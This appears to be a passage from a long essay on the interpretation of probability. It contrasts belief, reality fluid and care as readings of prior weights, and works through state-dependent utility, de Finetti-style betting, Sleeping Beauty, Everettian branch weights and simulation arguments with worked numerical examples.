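On the mainstream interpretation, only one possible world is real, and the agent is 75% confident that it is A. Wei Dai objects that which world is real seems arbitrary. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so if only one is real, we are very lucky to be alive. Since we know nothing about the process that made one world real, we also have no basis for choosing a prior.

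Perhaps every possible world is real, and the agent is 75% confident that it lives in world A. Then luck doesn't determine which world is real, but before observing anything, the agent has no reason to think it lives in one world rather than another. Equal weights would express this ignorance, but infinitely many worlds can't all have the same positive weight.

The weights could also be amounts of reality fluid, so that A is three times as real as B. Wei Dai objects that the distribution of the fluid seems arbitrary and that we know nothing about what determines it, which is much the same as his objection to a single real world.

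Finally, all the worlds might be real, with the agent caring three times as much about what happens in A. This weighting is arbitrary too, but people may be allowed to have arbitrary values. Wei Dai also describes this interpretation less favorably, as adding another hard problem to those already grouped under "values", where it may never be solved.

Wei Dai's general worry is that a prior should represent complete ignorance, yet any particular prior contains information. Anyone who examines a universal prior can work out which universal computer defines it, and a completely ignorant agent could not have had that information. He argues that appealing to useful information evolution built into our genes does not solve the problem. We can trust our genes only to the extent that evolution resembles Bayesian updating, and in that case evolution needed a prior of its own.

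He leans towards the care reading, on which the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, because it accommodates arbitrariness best. It also fits his view that ordinary updating is an approximation to UDT that works in most situations. On the alternative, realist reading, the weights reflect a fact, such as which world is actual or how much reality fluid each world has.

### What choices reveal

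One of Wei Dai's readers suggested asking what we can do with probabilities instead of what they are. For comparison, mathematicians can define the ordered pair (*a*, *b*) as the set {{*a*}, {*a*, *b*}}, but many regard this as an encoding, since any other construction that behaves like an ordered pair would work as well.

When we make a choice, we use a world's weight only to multiply a utility. Suppose that Ines and Tom are loading a relief ship for a settlement beyond the horizon, where the climate is either cold or hot. Heaters would do 10 units of good in the cold world, sunshades would do 50 in the hot world, and neither would do any good in the other. Ines is 90% confident that the settlement is cold, and values a unit of good equally in either world. Tom thinks the two climates are equally likely, but he cares nine times as much about what happens in the cold world.

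| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the cold world | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the hot world | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of a unit of good in the cold world | 1 | 1.8 |
| Utility of a unit of good in the hot world | 1 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility of heaters | 0.9 × 10 × 1 = 9 | 0.5 × 10 × 1.8 = 9 |
| Expected utility of sunshades | 0.1 × 50 × 1 = 5 | 0.5 × 50 × 0.2 = 5 |

They both send heaters. They would also agree about any other cargo, because a unit of good in the cold world adds 0.9 to both sums and a unit in the hot world adds 0.1. Both would switch to sunshades if the sunshades did more than 90 units of good.

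We can multiply a world's weight by any positive number and divide all the utilities in that world by the same number without changing the value of any act. An agent's choices therefore reveal only the product of weight and utility, not how much of it comes from confidence that the world is real and how much from care about what happens there.

More evidence doesn't make Ines and Tom disagree. Suppose they receive a clue before the ship leaves that is twice as likely if the settlement is hot. The ratio of Ines's weights falls from 9 : 1 to 9 : 2. Tom's weights become one third for cold and two thirds for hot. Multiplying these by his utilities of 1.8 and 0.2 gives 0.6 and about 0.133, which is also a ratio of 9 : 2.

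A higher utility can make up for a lower weight, but not for a weight of zero. So someone who pays Omega after seeing tails can't be using her present confidence as her weights, unless she values paying for its own sake. Someone who reads the weights as care can say that the payer still cares about the world where the coin landed heads.

Ines and Tom may still be in different states of mind. If you asked them how likely the settlement was to be cold, they would give different answers. If they could visit it and found it hot, Ines would be more surprised than Tom. But neither of them can visit it, so the difference between them can never show up as surprise.

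The argument also doesn't favour care over belief. Just as we can redescribe Ines's confidence as concern, we can redescribe Tom's concern as confidence.

### When the same prize has a different value

Economists and statisticians call Tom's utilities state-dependent, because the value of a good depends on which state the world is in. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theory that derives a utility function and a unique probability for each event from an agent's preferences. But according to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the probability is unique only under the theory's implicit assumption that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state.

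Savage's axioms rule out some state-dependent utilities, such as those of an agent who prefers tea to coffee in one state and coffee to tea in another. But they don't rule out Tom's, because he prefers more good to less in both worlds and differs from Ines only in how large the gaps in utility are. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined this problem in 1990, and later writers conclude that the axioms leave the agent's probabilities essentially undetermined.

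Suppose, for example, that a dollar will buy 100 yen if one party wins an election and 200 yen if the other does. A trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the first party wins and receiving a dollar if the second wins. If a dollar has the same value to her either way, she must consider the two results equally likely. But she is also indifferent between receiving 100 yen if the first party wins and 200 yen if the second does. If it is a yen that has the same value to her either way, she must give the first party a probability of two thirds. Her choices fit both descriptions, so we cannot work out what she believes without knowing which currency has a stable value to her.

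The simplest way to restore a unique probability is to assume that some prize has the same utility in every state. This is often reasonable. A banknote is worth about the same to the walker whether or not it rains, so the bets he accepts are a fair guide to how likely he thinks rain is. It is much less clear which prize would have the same utility across worlds with different laws. Even if a happy planet in a simple world is just like one in a complicated world, the agent might care more about the one in the simple world, and assuming that the two have equal utility rules this out without argument.

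The economist Edi Karni and his colleagues took another approach, adding a second set of preferences. In 1983, Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed how to recover the probabilities if we also know what the agent would prefer given some hypothetical probabilities for the states. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* uses lotteries that determine both the state and the prize. Each set of preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the two sets must match for prizes within any single state.

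We could use lotteries of this kind to tell Ines and Tom apart. One lottery might give a 50% chance of a cold settlement that receives 10 units of good, and another a 50% chance of a hot settlement that receives 50. Otherwise, each lottery gives an outcome that Ines and Tom both value at zero. For Ines, the first lottery is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second 0.5 × 50 = 25, so she chooses the second. For Tom, the first is worth 0.5 × 18 = 9 and the second 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he chooses the first. Because the lotteries fix the chances, only differences in care can affect their choices. We can then divide the care out of the weights implied by their ordinary choices to recover their beliefs.

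The result determines probabilities only among states in which the agent cares which prize she gets. This limit matters for unobservable outcomes, because if she doesn't care at all what happens beyond the horizon, her choices can't reveal how likely she thinks any of it is.

Nobody can run a lottery over the climate of a settlement that already exists, so we would have to ask Ines and Tom what they would choose. This seems fair in their case, because we can easily imagine a coin toss deciding which planet the settlers landed on. A lottery over the laws of physics is harder to imagine. And someone who thinks that all possible worlds are equally real can object to the idea of a 50% chance that a given world is the actual one. The method can't settle the dispute between a realist and an opponent, because the opponent can refuse to answer the question.

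### Preferences without existence

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant extended the reading of probability as care in 2014. Wei Dai's version assumes that all possible worlds are real. Garrabrant does without this assumption and defends what he calls "preferences without existence" in a dialogue between two characters.

B wants the laws of mathematics to be such that creatures with long, happy and interesting lives arise from simple initial conditions, and he would want this even if our universe were the only thing that existed. A discovers that he wants it too, but says that the preference is negligible compared with what he wants for things that really exist. B replies that this comparison doesn't mean much to him, because he doesn't think existence is a real thing.

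A then asks how B can have beliefs, since without existence, Solomonoff induction can't tell him how likely different worlds are to exist. B says he doesn't need it to. He already cares more about simple universes than complicated ones, so he maximizes utility weighted by simplicity, and this comes out exactly the same as what A does.

B can learn from experience the way the updateless agent with the urn does, without denying that the histories he ignores exist. He brings an umbrella when the sky is dark because it soon rains in most of the simple histories where someone with his memories sees a dark sky.

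A forum discussion of this view produced an alternative that many people may find easier to accept, in which the agent cares about everybody equally but says that people in simple universes have more copies. Like Hutter's argument about junk bits, it relies on the idea that a larger share of all possible strings generates a simple universe than a complicated one, but it applies this idea to endless strings. The alternative gives the same weights as caring less about people in complicated universes, without favouring anyone, but it requires the agent to treat shares of an infinite set of strings as if they were numbers of people.

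Dávid Matolcsi prefers Garrabrant's position to a belief in reality fluid, but he has no great love of mathematically simple universes. He suggests that one could instead rank worlds by how dramatic they are, giving a weight of one half to the most dramatic, one quarter to the next, and so on, so that the weights sum to 1. This appeals to him about as much as weighting worlds by simplicity.

One defence of the universal prior doesn't require anyone to value simplicity. A human brain holds a finite amount of information, so it can't contain infinitely many special concerns. If a program of *n* bits can describe how someone distributes her care, the universal prior gives every world at least about 2^−*n* times the weight that she does, so nothing she cares about gets zero weight. But the person who made this argument on the forum cautiously concluded that an agent with the universal prior may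 look fairly reasonable to us and still have what we would consider the wrong values. If *n* is 100, the prior could still underweight a world by a factor of about 10^30.

### Two versions of UDASSA

When Christiano defended UDASSA in 2011, Wei Dai asked him whether its distribution measured how much each observer-moment objectively exists or how much Christiano cared about each one. Wei Dai said he was still going back and forth between the two. He usually reserved the name UDASSA for the objective version, and he proposed calling the other "UDT-UMC", short for updateless decision theory with a universal measure of care.

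The two versions can use the same formula, but they differ in what follows when someone dislikes its answer. The person in a simulation, for example, would rather move to a computer half as thick than toss a coin for her survival. If the formula measures how much of her exists, the two options are equally bad and her preference is a mistake. If it measures how much she cares, her preference is evidence that the formula is wrong about how much she cares. Wei Dai points out that human values may well be complicated, in which case there is no reason for our measure of care to be as simple as possible.

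Both versions leave room for error. Wei Dai thought a notion of simplicity based on universal Turing machines was unlikely to be right under either one. People chose that model of computation because it is useful for reasoning about practical computers, so there is no particular reason for it to match either the true distribution of reality fluid or what we care about. But while someone who is wrong about the fluid has no way to find out, someone who is wrong about her own values can at least think about more cases and notice which answers she can't accept.

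### Caring about every branch

Philosophers of physics developed a version of the care reading for quantum mechanics several years before Wei Dai's post. On the Everett (or many-worlds) interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. If Alice measures the spin of a particle, she will have one successor who sees "up" and another who sees "down". Alice knows that both results will happen, so it is unclear what a probability of 0.7 for "down" could mean.

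In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) rejects the claim by some defenders of the interpretation that Alice should still feel uncertain about which successor she will become. She thinks that Alice's survival consists only of links of memory, structure and causation, and both successors have these links to Alice. There is no further fact about which of them is Alice, so Alice has nothing to be uncertain about. She will see "up" and she will see "down", though nobody will see both at once.

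Alice still has decisions to make. In one of Greaves's examples, she can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, the successor who sees "up" will have to eat olives, which she hates, and the successor who sees "down" will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Suppose olives are worth −1, nothing 0 and chocolate 1. If "down" has a weight of 0.7 and "up" has a weight of 0.3, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she should sign. This is the usual expected-utility calculation, but on Greaves's account, the weights measure how much Alice cares about each successor.

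She thinks Alice may not choose these numbers freely, because a rational person cares about the branches in proportion to the weights given by the Born rule. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to derive this from principles of rational choice. One of their assumptions was that an agent shouldn't care how someone measures a quantity, as long as the initial state and the payoffs stay the same.

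Greaves considers that assumption more contentious than it looks. Someone might care equally about every branch because all the branches are equally real. If a direct measurement produces one branch for "up" and one for "down", she gives each result half of her concern. If another way of measuring the same spin uses a second system and produces three branches for "up" and seven for "down", she gives "down" seven tenths. Telling her that the method of measurement can't matter would beg the question.

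Her position also fails because nobody can count the branches. The boundaries between them are only approximate, and drawing them slightly differently can change the number of branches enormously while hardly affecting their total weight. Since this rival fails and no other plausible one is known, Greaves recommends accepting the Born rule as more or less a basic principle of rationality. She compares it to self-interest. If survival consists only of links between earlier and later stages of a person, no argument can force anyone to care about their later stages, but we still think it reasonable to do so.

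In *Probability in the Everett World*, the philosopher Huw Price imagines a woman called Heretic, who applies the Born rule to a systematically altered version of the quantum state. When the real state gives "up" and "down" equal weight, she gives them one third and two thirds. She therefore prefers a game that pays on "down" to one that pays the same amount on "up", whereas someone who applies the rule to the real state is indifferent. If the world had a single history, a long run of results could show Heretic that she was wrong. But in the Everett picture every sequence of results occurs, so Price asks what it would mean for one set of weights to be correct.

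Greaves hopes that experimental evidence can help. She argues that an agent who cares about branches in proportion to their Born weights should also treat physicists' results as confirming quantum mechanics. Price sees two difficulties. First, an Everettian who sees "heads" on a quantum coin knows that "tails" has occurred as well. She would have expected this total evidence whatever the weights were, so she seems to learn nothing about them from it. Second, Price points out that the usual defence of updating is that an agent who updates badly would lose bets. This defence assumes that the agent already has sensible betting odds across branches, which the evidence was supposed to provide.

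He illustrates the first difficulty with a puzzle about sleep. A fair coin assigns Beauty to one of two groups. Experimenters wake the first group on a single random day out of five. They wake the second on all five days, erasing their memories each time. Beauty wakes and learns that it is Thursday. She had a one in five chance of being woken on Thursday in the first group and was certain to be in the second, so she might conclude that she is in the second with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or five sixths. If Everettians may reason in the same way, any result supports a theory on which every result occurs. In a later paper, Greaves rejected this way of updating as absurd. Price suspects that the updating is fine and the Everett view is absurd, though he allows that calling this a refutation may be too strong.

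Heretic is a problem for Greaves because she wants to call Heretic irrational. On Wei Dai's care reading, Heretic can just be a person with unusual concerns. But physicists seem to learn the weights of quantum outcomes in the laboratory, and nobody does experiments to find out what they value. A defender of the care reading could reply that we care about worlds according to how simple their laws are, and that experiments show us which laws govern the histories we are in. This reply moves the explanation back to the prior over worlds, where there is no physical quantity like a quantum amplitude to measure.

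### Looking for reality fluid

Matolcsi's main complaint about reality fluid is that we could never get any feedback about where it is. If the other side of his room had very little of it, he wouldn't notice anything when he walked over there.

The fluid and the colony beyond the horizon are both unobservable, so the complaint against the fluid must rest on something more. In Yudkowsky's terms, the colony is an implied invisible, while the fluid looks like an additional one, because no tested law implies anything about amounts of existence.

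A believer in the fluid might say that we do have some evidence, because our moment is more likely to be one with a lot of fluid. If one theory gives this moment eight times the share of fluid that another does, the self-selection assumption favours the first theory by eight to one. Our orderly experience would then be evidence against theories that put nearly all the fluid in chaotic moments.

Matolcsi doesn't accept this step. Someone who lives in a moment with very little fluid might be able to affect later moments that have a lot. If she assumes that her own moment has a lot, she will get the distribution wrong and may make bad decisions for the people in those later moments. He also imagines that most of the fluid is in worlds with seven dimensions of space, whose inhabitants run many simulations of three-dimensional worlds. We might then learn more from our surroundings about what interests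 powerful simulators than about where the fluid is.

Even if we allow the believer this evidence, it reveals very little about how the fluid is distributed. One theory might spread the fluid evenly over all orderly galaxies, while another gives extra to those beyond our horizon and leaves our own share unchanged. Both give our moment the same weight, so the evidence can't favour either. Yet a person deciding where to send help needs to know which theory is true.

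Matolcsi adds that even if the fluid existed, he would still have to decide whether to care about worlds in proportion to how much of it they have. A person could consistently care only about worlds with a teapot floating in the asteroid belt. Matolcsi would think this silly and advise the person to reflect more, but he couldn't show that it was a mistake. This argument is less damaging than it seems, because it also applies to ordinary probability. The philosopher David Papineau asked why we must treat physical chance as relevant to what we should do, and nobody has a much better answer than that it obviously is. The lack of evidence about the fluid is a more serious problem. The view that one world is actual doesn't have this problem, since observation can at least rule out many candidates for the actual world.

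### Choosing the worlds where one wins

If no fact determines the weights, an agent might choose convenient ones. A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* pointed out that the simplicity prior allows the world to do horrible things to him, including killing him. If he may choose which worlds count, he said, he would much rather adopt a "wishful thinking" prior on which everything works out as he would like. There are presumably infinitely many worlds where he wins without effort, and there are also worlds where he gets what he wants in proportion to how much of his skin he has covered in red paint. He asked why he should pay special attention to the simple worlds.

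Wei Dai replied that the reader wouldn't adopt the wishful prior because "that's not your actual prior". In his view, the reader already cares about worlds where things go badly and wants to make them better. The reader rejects the wishful prior for the same reason that he doesn't change his utility function to give everything infinite utility. As a test, Wei Dai asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real and you had to decide which ones to care about. If you wouldn't, you apparently care more about simple worlds already.

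The reply works because an agent has to use its present weights to evaluate a change of weights. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has one chance in ten million of winning $1 million. By the agent's present weights, that chance is worth 10 cents, so buying the ticket loses 90 cents. If the agent switched to weights that gave winning a weight of one half, buying the ticket would seem to gain it $499,999. But the switch would lead it to buy the ticket, which is still a 90-cent loss by its present weights. So an agent that cares about ordinary worlds has no reason to switch.

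Wei Dai also thinks that people's wishful thinking has another source, a part of the brain that rewards us for expecting good things even when bad reasoning produced the expectation. People who think wishfully are therefore misjudging what their own priors imply. The reader called the lottery test a good point but still thought there was a question about what he would actually experience. When he was younger, he had tried wishing hard for things and had experienced failure, which suggested to him that one simple world is real after all.

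His memories rule out worlds where his past wishes came true, but not worlds where wishes start to work tomorrow. To dismiss those, he needs a prior that gives them little weight, whether the prior expresses belief or care. A realist can say that a person who expects her wishes to start working is probably mistaken about the world. On the care reading, if she cares only about worlds where they start working, she has made no mistake, and all the disasters happen to people she doesn't care about. Wei Dai accepts that choosing the initial weights becomes a job for moral philosophy.

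Wei Dai's reply therefore answers the objection for an agent whose weights are already settled. The lottery test suggests that most people have settled weights for worlds that differ in ordinary, observable ways, but it doesn't show that they have them for worlds that differ only beyond the horizon. The launchers might find, on reflection, that they have never cared more about worlds where distant ships continue than about worlds where they vanish. They could then choose to care only about worlds where ships vanish, and save the 20 units that a launch costs. His reply gives them no reason to avoid this choice, because they have no existing weights that count against it.

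## Turning questions about unobservable facts into bets

The launchers may not know whether they already have weights for worlds that differ only beyond the horizon. People often find out how strongly they believe something by asking themselves which bets they would accept. A walker who would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains treats rain as 60% likely. Some thinkers have argued that a probability is nothing more than a willingness to bet at certain odds. If they are right, the launchers can work out their weights by asking themselves which bets they would prefer.

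### Bets that somebody has to settle

In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He thought the old method of offering a bet was sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich and some people enjoy gambling. So he replaced money with outcomes that the person ranks by preference.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets for small sums of money. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) describes his method as a game. A bookmaker names a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that pays $1 if some statement is true. A gambler then decides whether to buy or sell tickets, and how many. The bookmaker has to accept the trade, so his safest course is to name the price he considers fair.

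Suppose a bookmaker will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, and he prices both "it will rain" and "it won't rain" at $0.60. A gambler sells him both tickets for $1.20. Only one of them will pay $1, so the bookmaker loses 20 cents whatever the weather. De Finetti proved in 1931 that a bookmaker avoids all such certain losses if and only if his prices obey the laws of probability.

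The players must bet on a statement whose truth they don't yet know but can eventually check. De Finetti required them to agree beforehand on what would verify or disprove it, and he used "event" only for statements that meet this condition. Whether something is an event therefore depends on who is betting. The rescue of the village school is an event for the dying man's executor and his cousin, but not for the dying man.

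Flaminio and colleagues compare the statement that it will rain tomorrow in Russell Square, London, with the statement that a certain exact number of raindrops fell there last winter. Nobody will ever find out whether the second statement is true, so a bet on it will never pay out, and a gambler who pays anything for that bet is sure to lose her money. Flaminio and colleagues prove that 0 is the only acceptable price for such a bet.

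A ticket on the opposite statement, that some other number of drops fell, is also worth 0. But one of the two statements must be true, so the prices should add up to 1. Both are 0 only because nobody will pay out. Tickets on the colony's fate would be worth 0 for the same reason, however confident the launchers were that it was thriving.

The players could agree to return the stakes if nobody can settle the bet. De Finetti used a similar rule for conditional probabilities, in which a bet on one event given another is called off if the second event doesn't happen (Baratgin, *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*). But the launchers already know they would get their money back, so they could agree to any price without risk. Neither rule reveals what the launchers believe, because every ticket is worth 0 under one and every price is equally good under the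 other.

Some statements can be confirmed if they are true but may never be refuted if they are false. One example is the statement that a running computer program will eventually stop. If it stops, the players will see it stop, but if it runs forever, they may never be able to be sure of this. Flaminio and colleagues find that such a statement is neither an event nor wholly inaccessible. The claim that the colony ship will someday turn back and reappear, with no deadline set, is similar.

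Flaminio and Hosni, in *The epistemic structure of de Finetti's betting problem*, conclude that it is irrational to bet on something whose truth the players will never learn. This seems right if the prize is money that another player has to hand over. But the dying man's bequest is also a kind of gamble on an outcome he won't see, and it isn't irrational, because the money can help the school without anyone reporting back to him. To bet on the colony, the launchers would need a prize that can likewise do good without their learning the outcome.

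### Choosing the prize

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi wants to be able to say that a friend is wrong to give a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. This is hard if probabilities are purely subjective. He finds that confusing questions often become clearer when some action depends on them, so he considers defining a probability by the odds at which he would be equally willing to take either side of a bet. He tries three different prizes for the bet.

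He tests the idea on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" answer one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

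Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can make a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she bets once and wins $2, and if it lands tails, she bets twice and loses $2 in total. She breaks even on average, so the odds imply that the probability of heads is one third. But if the researchers honour only one bet per experiment, she breaks even when she wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Those odds imply a probability of one half, even though she knows the same things about the coin in both cases.

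Another, more ordinary drawback of money is that its value can depend on how the bet turns out, as with the trader's dollars and yen. If you think there is a 20% chance of hyperinflation that would wipe out 99% of the dollar's value, you will prefer a bet that pays $1 if there is no hyperinflation to one that pays $10 if there is. Judged by the dollar amounts alone, your choice would imply that you put the chance of hyperinflation below 1 in 11.

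Matolcsi next tries bets whose prize is an experience, such as eating chocolate, which tastes as good during hyperinflation as at any other time. On this definition, an event has a probability of 10% if you are indifferent between a bet that lets you eat a piece of chocolate if the event happens and a bet that lets you eat one if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.1.

At each waking, Beauty can choose to receive chocolate either if the coin landed heads or if a fresh random number falls below *p*. If two chocolates are twice as good as one, even when she forgets the first, the bet on heads is worth half a chocolate on average. The bet on the random number gives her an average of *p* chocolates on heads and 2*p* on tails, or 1.5*p* overall. The two bets are equally good when *p* is one third.

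She might instead think that having exactly the same pleasure twice, with no memory of the first time, is no better than having it once. What matters then is her chance of having it at least once. The bet on heads still gives her one half. The random number gives her *p* on heads and 1 − (1 − *p*)² on tails, so the options are equally good when:

*p*/2 + (1 − (1 − *p*)²)/2 = 1/2

This simplifies to *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.382. Matolcsi thinks the second chocolate adds something, but less than the first, which puts his probability between 0.333 and 0.382.

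If we also work out what Beauty would accept in place of chocolate on tails, the numbers stop behaving like probabilities.

| Value of the second, identical chocolate | Heads | Tails | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Half as much | 0.354 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| Nothing | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.764 |

Beauty is certain that the coin landed either heads or tails, but only the first row adds up to 1. Even the method of drawing the random number matters. If the same number were used for both wakings, someone who doesn't value the second chocolate would settle on 0.5 for heads instead of 0.382.

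One of Matolcsi's readers objected that a person can't have exactly the same experience twice, because under quantum mechanics an unknown physical state can't be copied perfectly. He thought two slightly different pleasures should clearly count double, just as they would if two people ate the chocolate. That would bring the answer back to one third. But the argument still depends on a judgement about which pleasures count separately, which has nothing to do with the coin.

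*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) investigates whether a causal decision theorist could reach the policy that is best in advance by changing her beliefs about where or when she is. It requires that a theory of such beliefs not depend on the utilities in the problem. The chocolate definition fails this requirement because Beauty's answer changes with how much she values a second chocolate.

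The third prize is the happy planet that appears far away, whatever happens on Earth. Hyperinflation doesn't reduce its value, and nobody forgets it the way Beauty forgets her chocolate. If a planet can appear at each waking, and two planets are twice as good as one, the answer for heads is again one third. A launcher can also use this prize to bet on the colony. She can prefer that a happy planet appear if the colony is thriving, or that it appear if a random number falls below 0.9, even though she will never see either the colony or the planet. She doesn't have to collect her winnings, as de Finetti's gambler did, because they go to the people on the planet.

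The bet doesn't work for someone who cares only about her own experiences, because she doesn't mind whether the planet appears. Even someone who does care may not value every new planet equally. Suppose she thinks the universe is equally likely to be almost empty or already full of life, and she values an extra planet at 1 if it is almost empty and 0.5 if it is full. A planet that appears only if the universe is full is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to her, and a planet that appears with probability *p* in either case is worth 0.75*p*. She is indifferent between the two when *p* is one third, even though she thinks the probability of a full universe is one half.

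Another reader suggested betting in "probabilitrons", an imaginary unit that bettors want as much of as possible. This stipulation removes the problem of declining value, but it doesn't determine whether Beauty should add up the probabilitrons from both wakings. Also, nobody wants probabilitrons, so the bets people choose may tell us little about what they believe.

For ordinary questions, Matolcsi still finds it useful to bet in planets. When he gives a probability of rain, he means the odds at which he would bet in planets, assuming he doesn't live in a simulation. He can then compare the work he would lose by getting wet with the trouble of carrying an umbrella. For stranger questions, he would rather drop probabilities and ask what he has to decide.

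### Deciding without a probability

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns the Sleeping Beauty problem into a decision problem. He specifies the decision completely, including what she values, and uses a few principles to find her best choice without working out how confident she should be when she wakes. The theory is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) for agents who don't know which waking they are in or which copy they are.

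Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can pay *x* dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She will do the same at every waking, so she can compare buying always with buying never. The coin keeps its ordinary odds. Buying always gains 1 − *x* on heads and loses 2*x* on tails, so if she cares about her total winnings, it is worth:

0.5 × (1 − *x*) − 0.5 × 2*x* = 0.5 − 1.5*x*

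She should pay up to a third of a dollar. If she cares instead about how well her wakings go on average, two losses of *x* count the same as one. Buying is then worth 0.5 − *x*, so she should pay up to half a dollar. The coin and the memory loss are the same in both cases, and neither calculation uses a probability of heads given that she is awake.

This avoids the problem with the chocolate. The figure 0.382 is only the point at which a person with certain values switches from one prize to another, so it doesn't matter that it would be an odd probability for a fair coin. Armstrong makes the practical claim that following his theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

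*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) explains why values have so much influence in such cases. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, a process in your body determined when you woke, and you can study that process or look at a clock. But suppose someone makes a perfect duplicate of you, and you wonder which of the two you are. There are facts about each of them, but no process placed *you* in one body instead of the other. Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty.

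In one of her examples, five identical copies of a woman sleep for a year. Researchers assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and feed each in proportion to her number. Before they can notice how heavy they are, each has to bet on which number she received. They are identical, so they all bet the same way. Betting on 1 produces two winners, and betting on any of the others produces one. But suppose their body masses end up proportional to their food, and they care about each other in proportion to mass. The copy assigned 10 then has 10/18 of the total mass, more than the others combined, so they should all bet on 10.

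Adlam argues that this is really just a change in what the copies want, though we can also describe it as a change in how likely each copy thinks it is that she received the number 10. Someone who wants to win money betting on the weather still has to look at the sky, whereas the copies have nothing left to investigate once they have decided how much each winner matters, because that determines how they should bet. Adlam concludes that practical rationality can't require any particular probabilities here. It only rules out negative weights, which would lead the copies to accept bets that all of them are sure to lose.

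The same argument applies to Boltzmann brains, momentary observers that form by chance. Even if they greatly outnumber ordinary people with the same experiences, you can reasonably bet that you aren't one, because a Boltzmann brain that bet that it was one wouldn't last long enough to benefit from winning.

The Sleeping Beauty problem combines the two kinds of uncertainty. The coin is an ordinary physical process, but on tails nothing determines which of Beauty's two wakings is the present one. Adlam thinks her argument favours the "double halfer" position, on which Beauty gives heads a probability of one half both when she wakes and after she learns that it is the first waking. A double halfer who cares about her total winnings could still refuse to pay more than a third of a dollar for Armstrong's ticket.

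### Am I in a simulation?

Many people with exactly your experiences may exist inside computer simulations. Matolcsi argues that biological people use a minute fraction of the universe's energy during the millennium when their species either spreads to other planets or dies out. An advanced civilization could control far more. He thinks simulated people would vastly outweigh the originals even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilization spends a billionth of its resources simulating people in that period. Short simulations of one person making one decision need few resources, so they might be especially common.

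Imagine that Ines is loading a relief ship for a distant settlement. She has 99 simulated copies, and their simulations all stop at midnight. She cannot tell from her experience whether she is the original. How likely is it that she is in a simulation?

If the prize is a piece of chocolate now, and every copy's pleasure counts equally, the answer is 0.99. If identical pleasures count only once, Ines would have to give a probability of 1 both to being simulated and to not being simulated, which is absurd. This is because "chocolate if I am simulated" and "chocolate if I am not simulated" each guarantee that the pleasure occurs, while a lottery with a chance of winning below 1 might leave nobody with any chocolate.

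Matolcsi thinks this definition also fails when the prize is a happy planet, because the answer depends on where the planet appears. Suppose each winning copy adds a planet outside the simulations. A bet on being simulated then produces 99 planets, and a bet on a random number being below *p* produces 100*p* on average, so the answer is again 0.99. Now suppose that each planet appears in the winner's own surroundings, and that planets inside a simulation vanish at midnight before anyone has lived on them. Only the original's planet is worth anything, so the answer is 0.

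Ines can instead ask what to do, and the considerations that matter vary by decision. She has a good bottle of wine, which would give her 1 unit of pleasure tonight or 2 units tomorrow with a friend. All the copies make the same choice. If they open the bottle tonight, they get 100 units in total. If they wait, only the original drinks it, for a total of 2. If Ines cares equally about all of them, she should open it tonight.

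She also has to decide whether to finish loading the ship, which would take up her evening, worth 1 unit. The original's ship would do 1,000 units of good, and the other 99 ships will never reach anyone. Loading all 100 ships uses evenings worth 100 units in total and does 1,000 units of good, so she should finish loading.

| Decision | Total inside the simulations | Total outside | Best choice |
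|---|---|---|---|
| Open the wine tonight | 99 | 1 | Open it tonight |
| Keep it until tomorrow | 0 | 2 | |
| Load the ship | −99 | 1,000 − 1 | Load it |
| Take the evening off | 0 | 0 | |

So she should drink the wine, as she would if there were no tomorrow, but still load the ship for the people who will need it much later. Almost all of the copies are inside simulations, but most of the good done by loading the ship happens outside them. If the ship would do less than 100 units of good, the lost evenings would outweigh it.

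Ordinary expected utility leads to the same choice. If the probability of being the original is 0.01, loading the ship has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 − 1 = 9. But someone who stopped at "I am almost certainly in a simulation" might wrongly conclude that nothing she does about the future matters.

The example depends on the simulations being short. If they ran for centuries and included the settlers, the simulated ships would do 99 times as much good as the original. Simulators who responded to what Ines did could change the result again. If she cared only about the original, she would keep the wine. Adlam therefore thinks that supporters of the simulation hypothesis should say only that if you care equally about all your identical copies, you should assign a high probability to being in a simulation.

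Two of Matolcsi's readers reached similar views for different reasons. One thought that because we can't tell simulations from reality, we should treat each act as having effects in both. The other thought that the original's acts probably matter more, because they can affect everything that comes later, including which simulations people run.

Whether anyone runs such simulations, how many there are and how long they last are ordinary facts, even if Ines can never check them. She needs probabilities for them before she can calculate what to do. The only question she can leave out of the calculation is "which of these copies am I?"

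### Whether betting odds are beliefs

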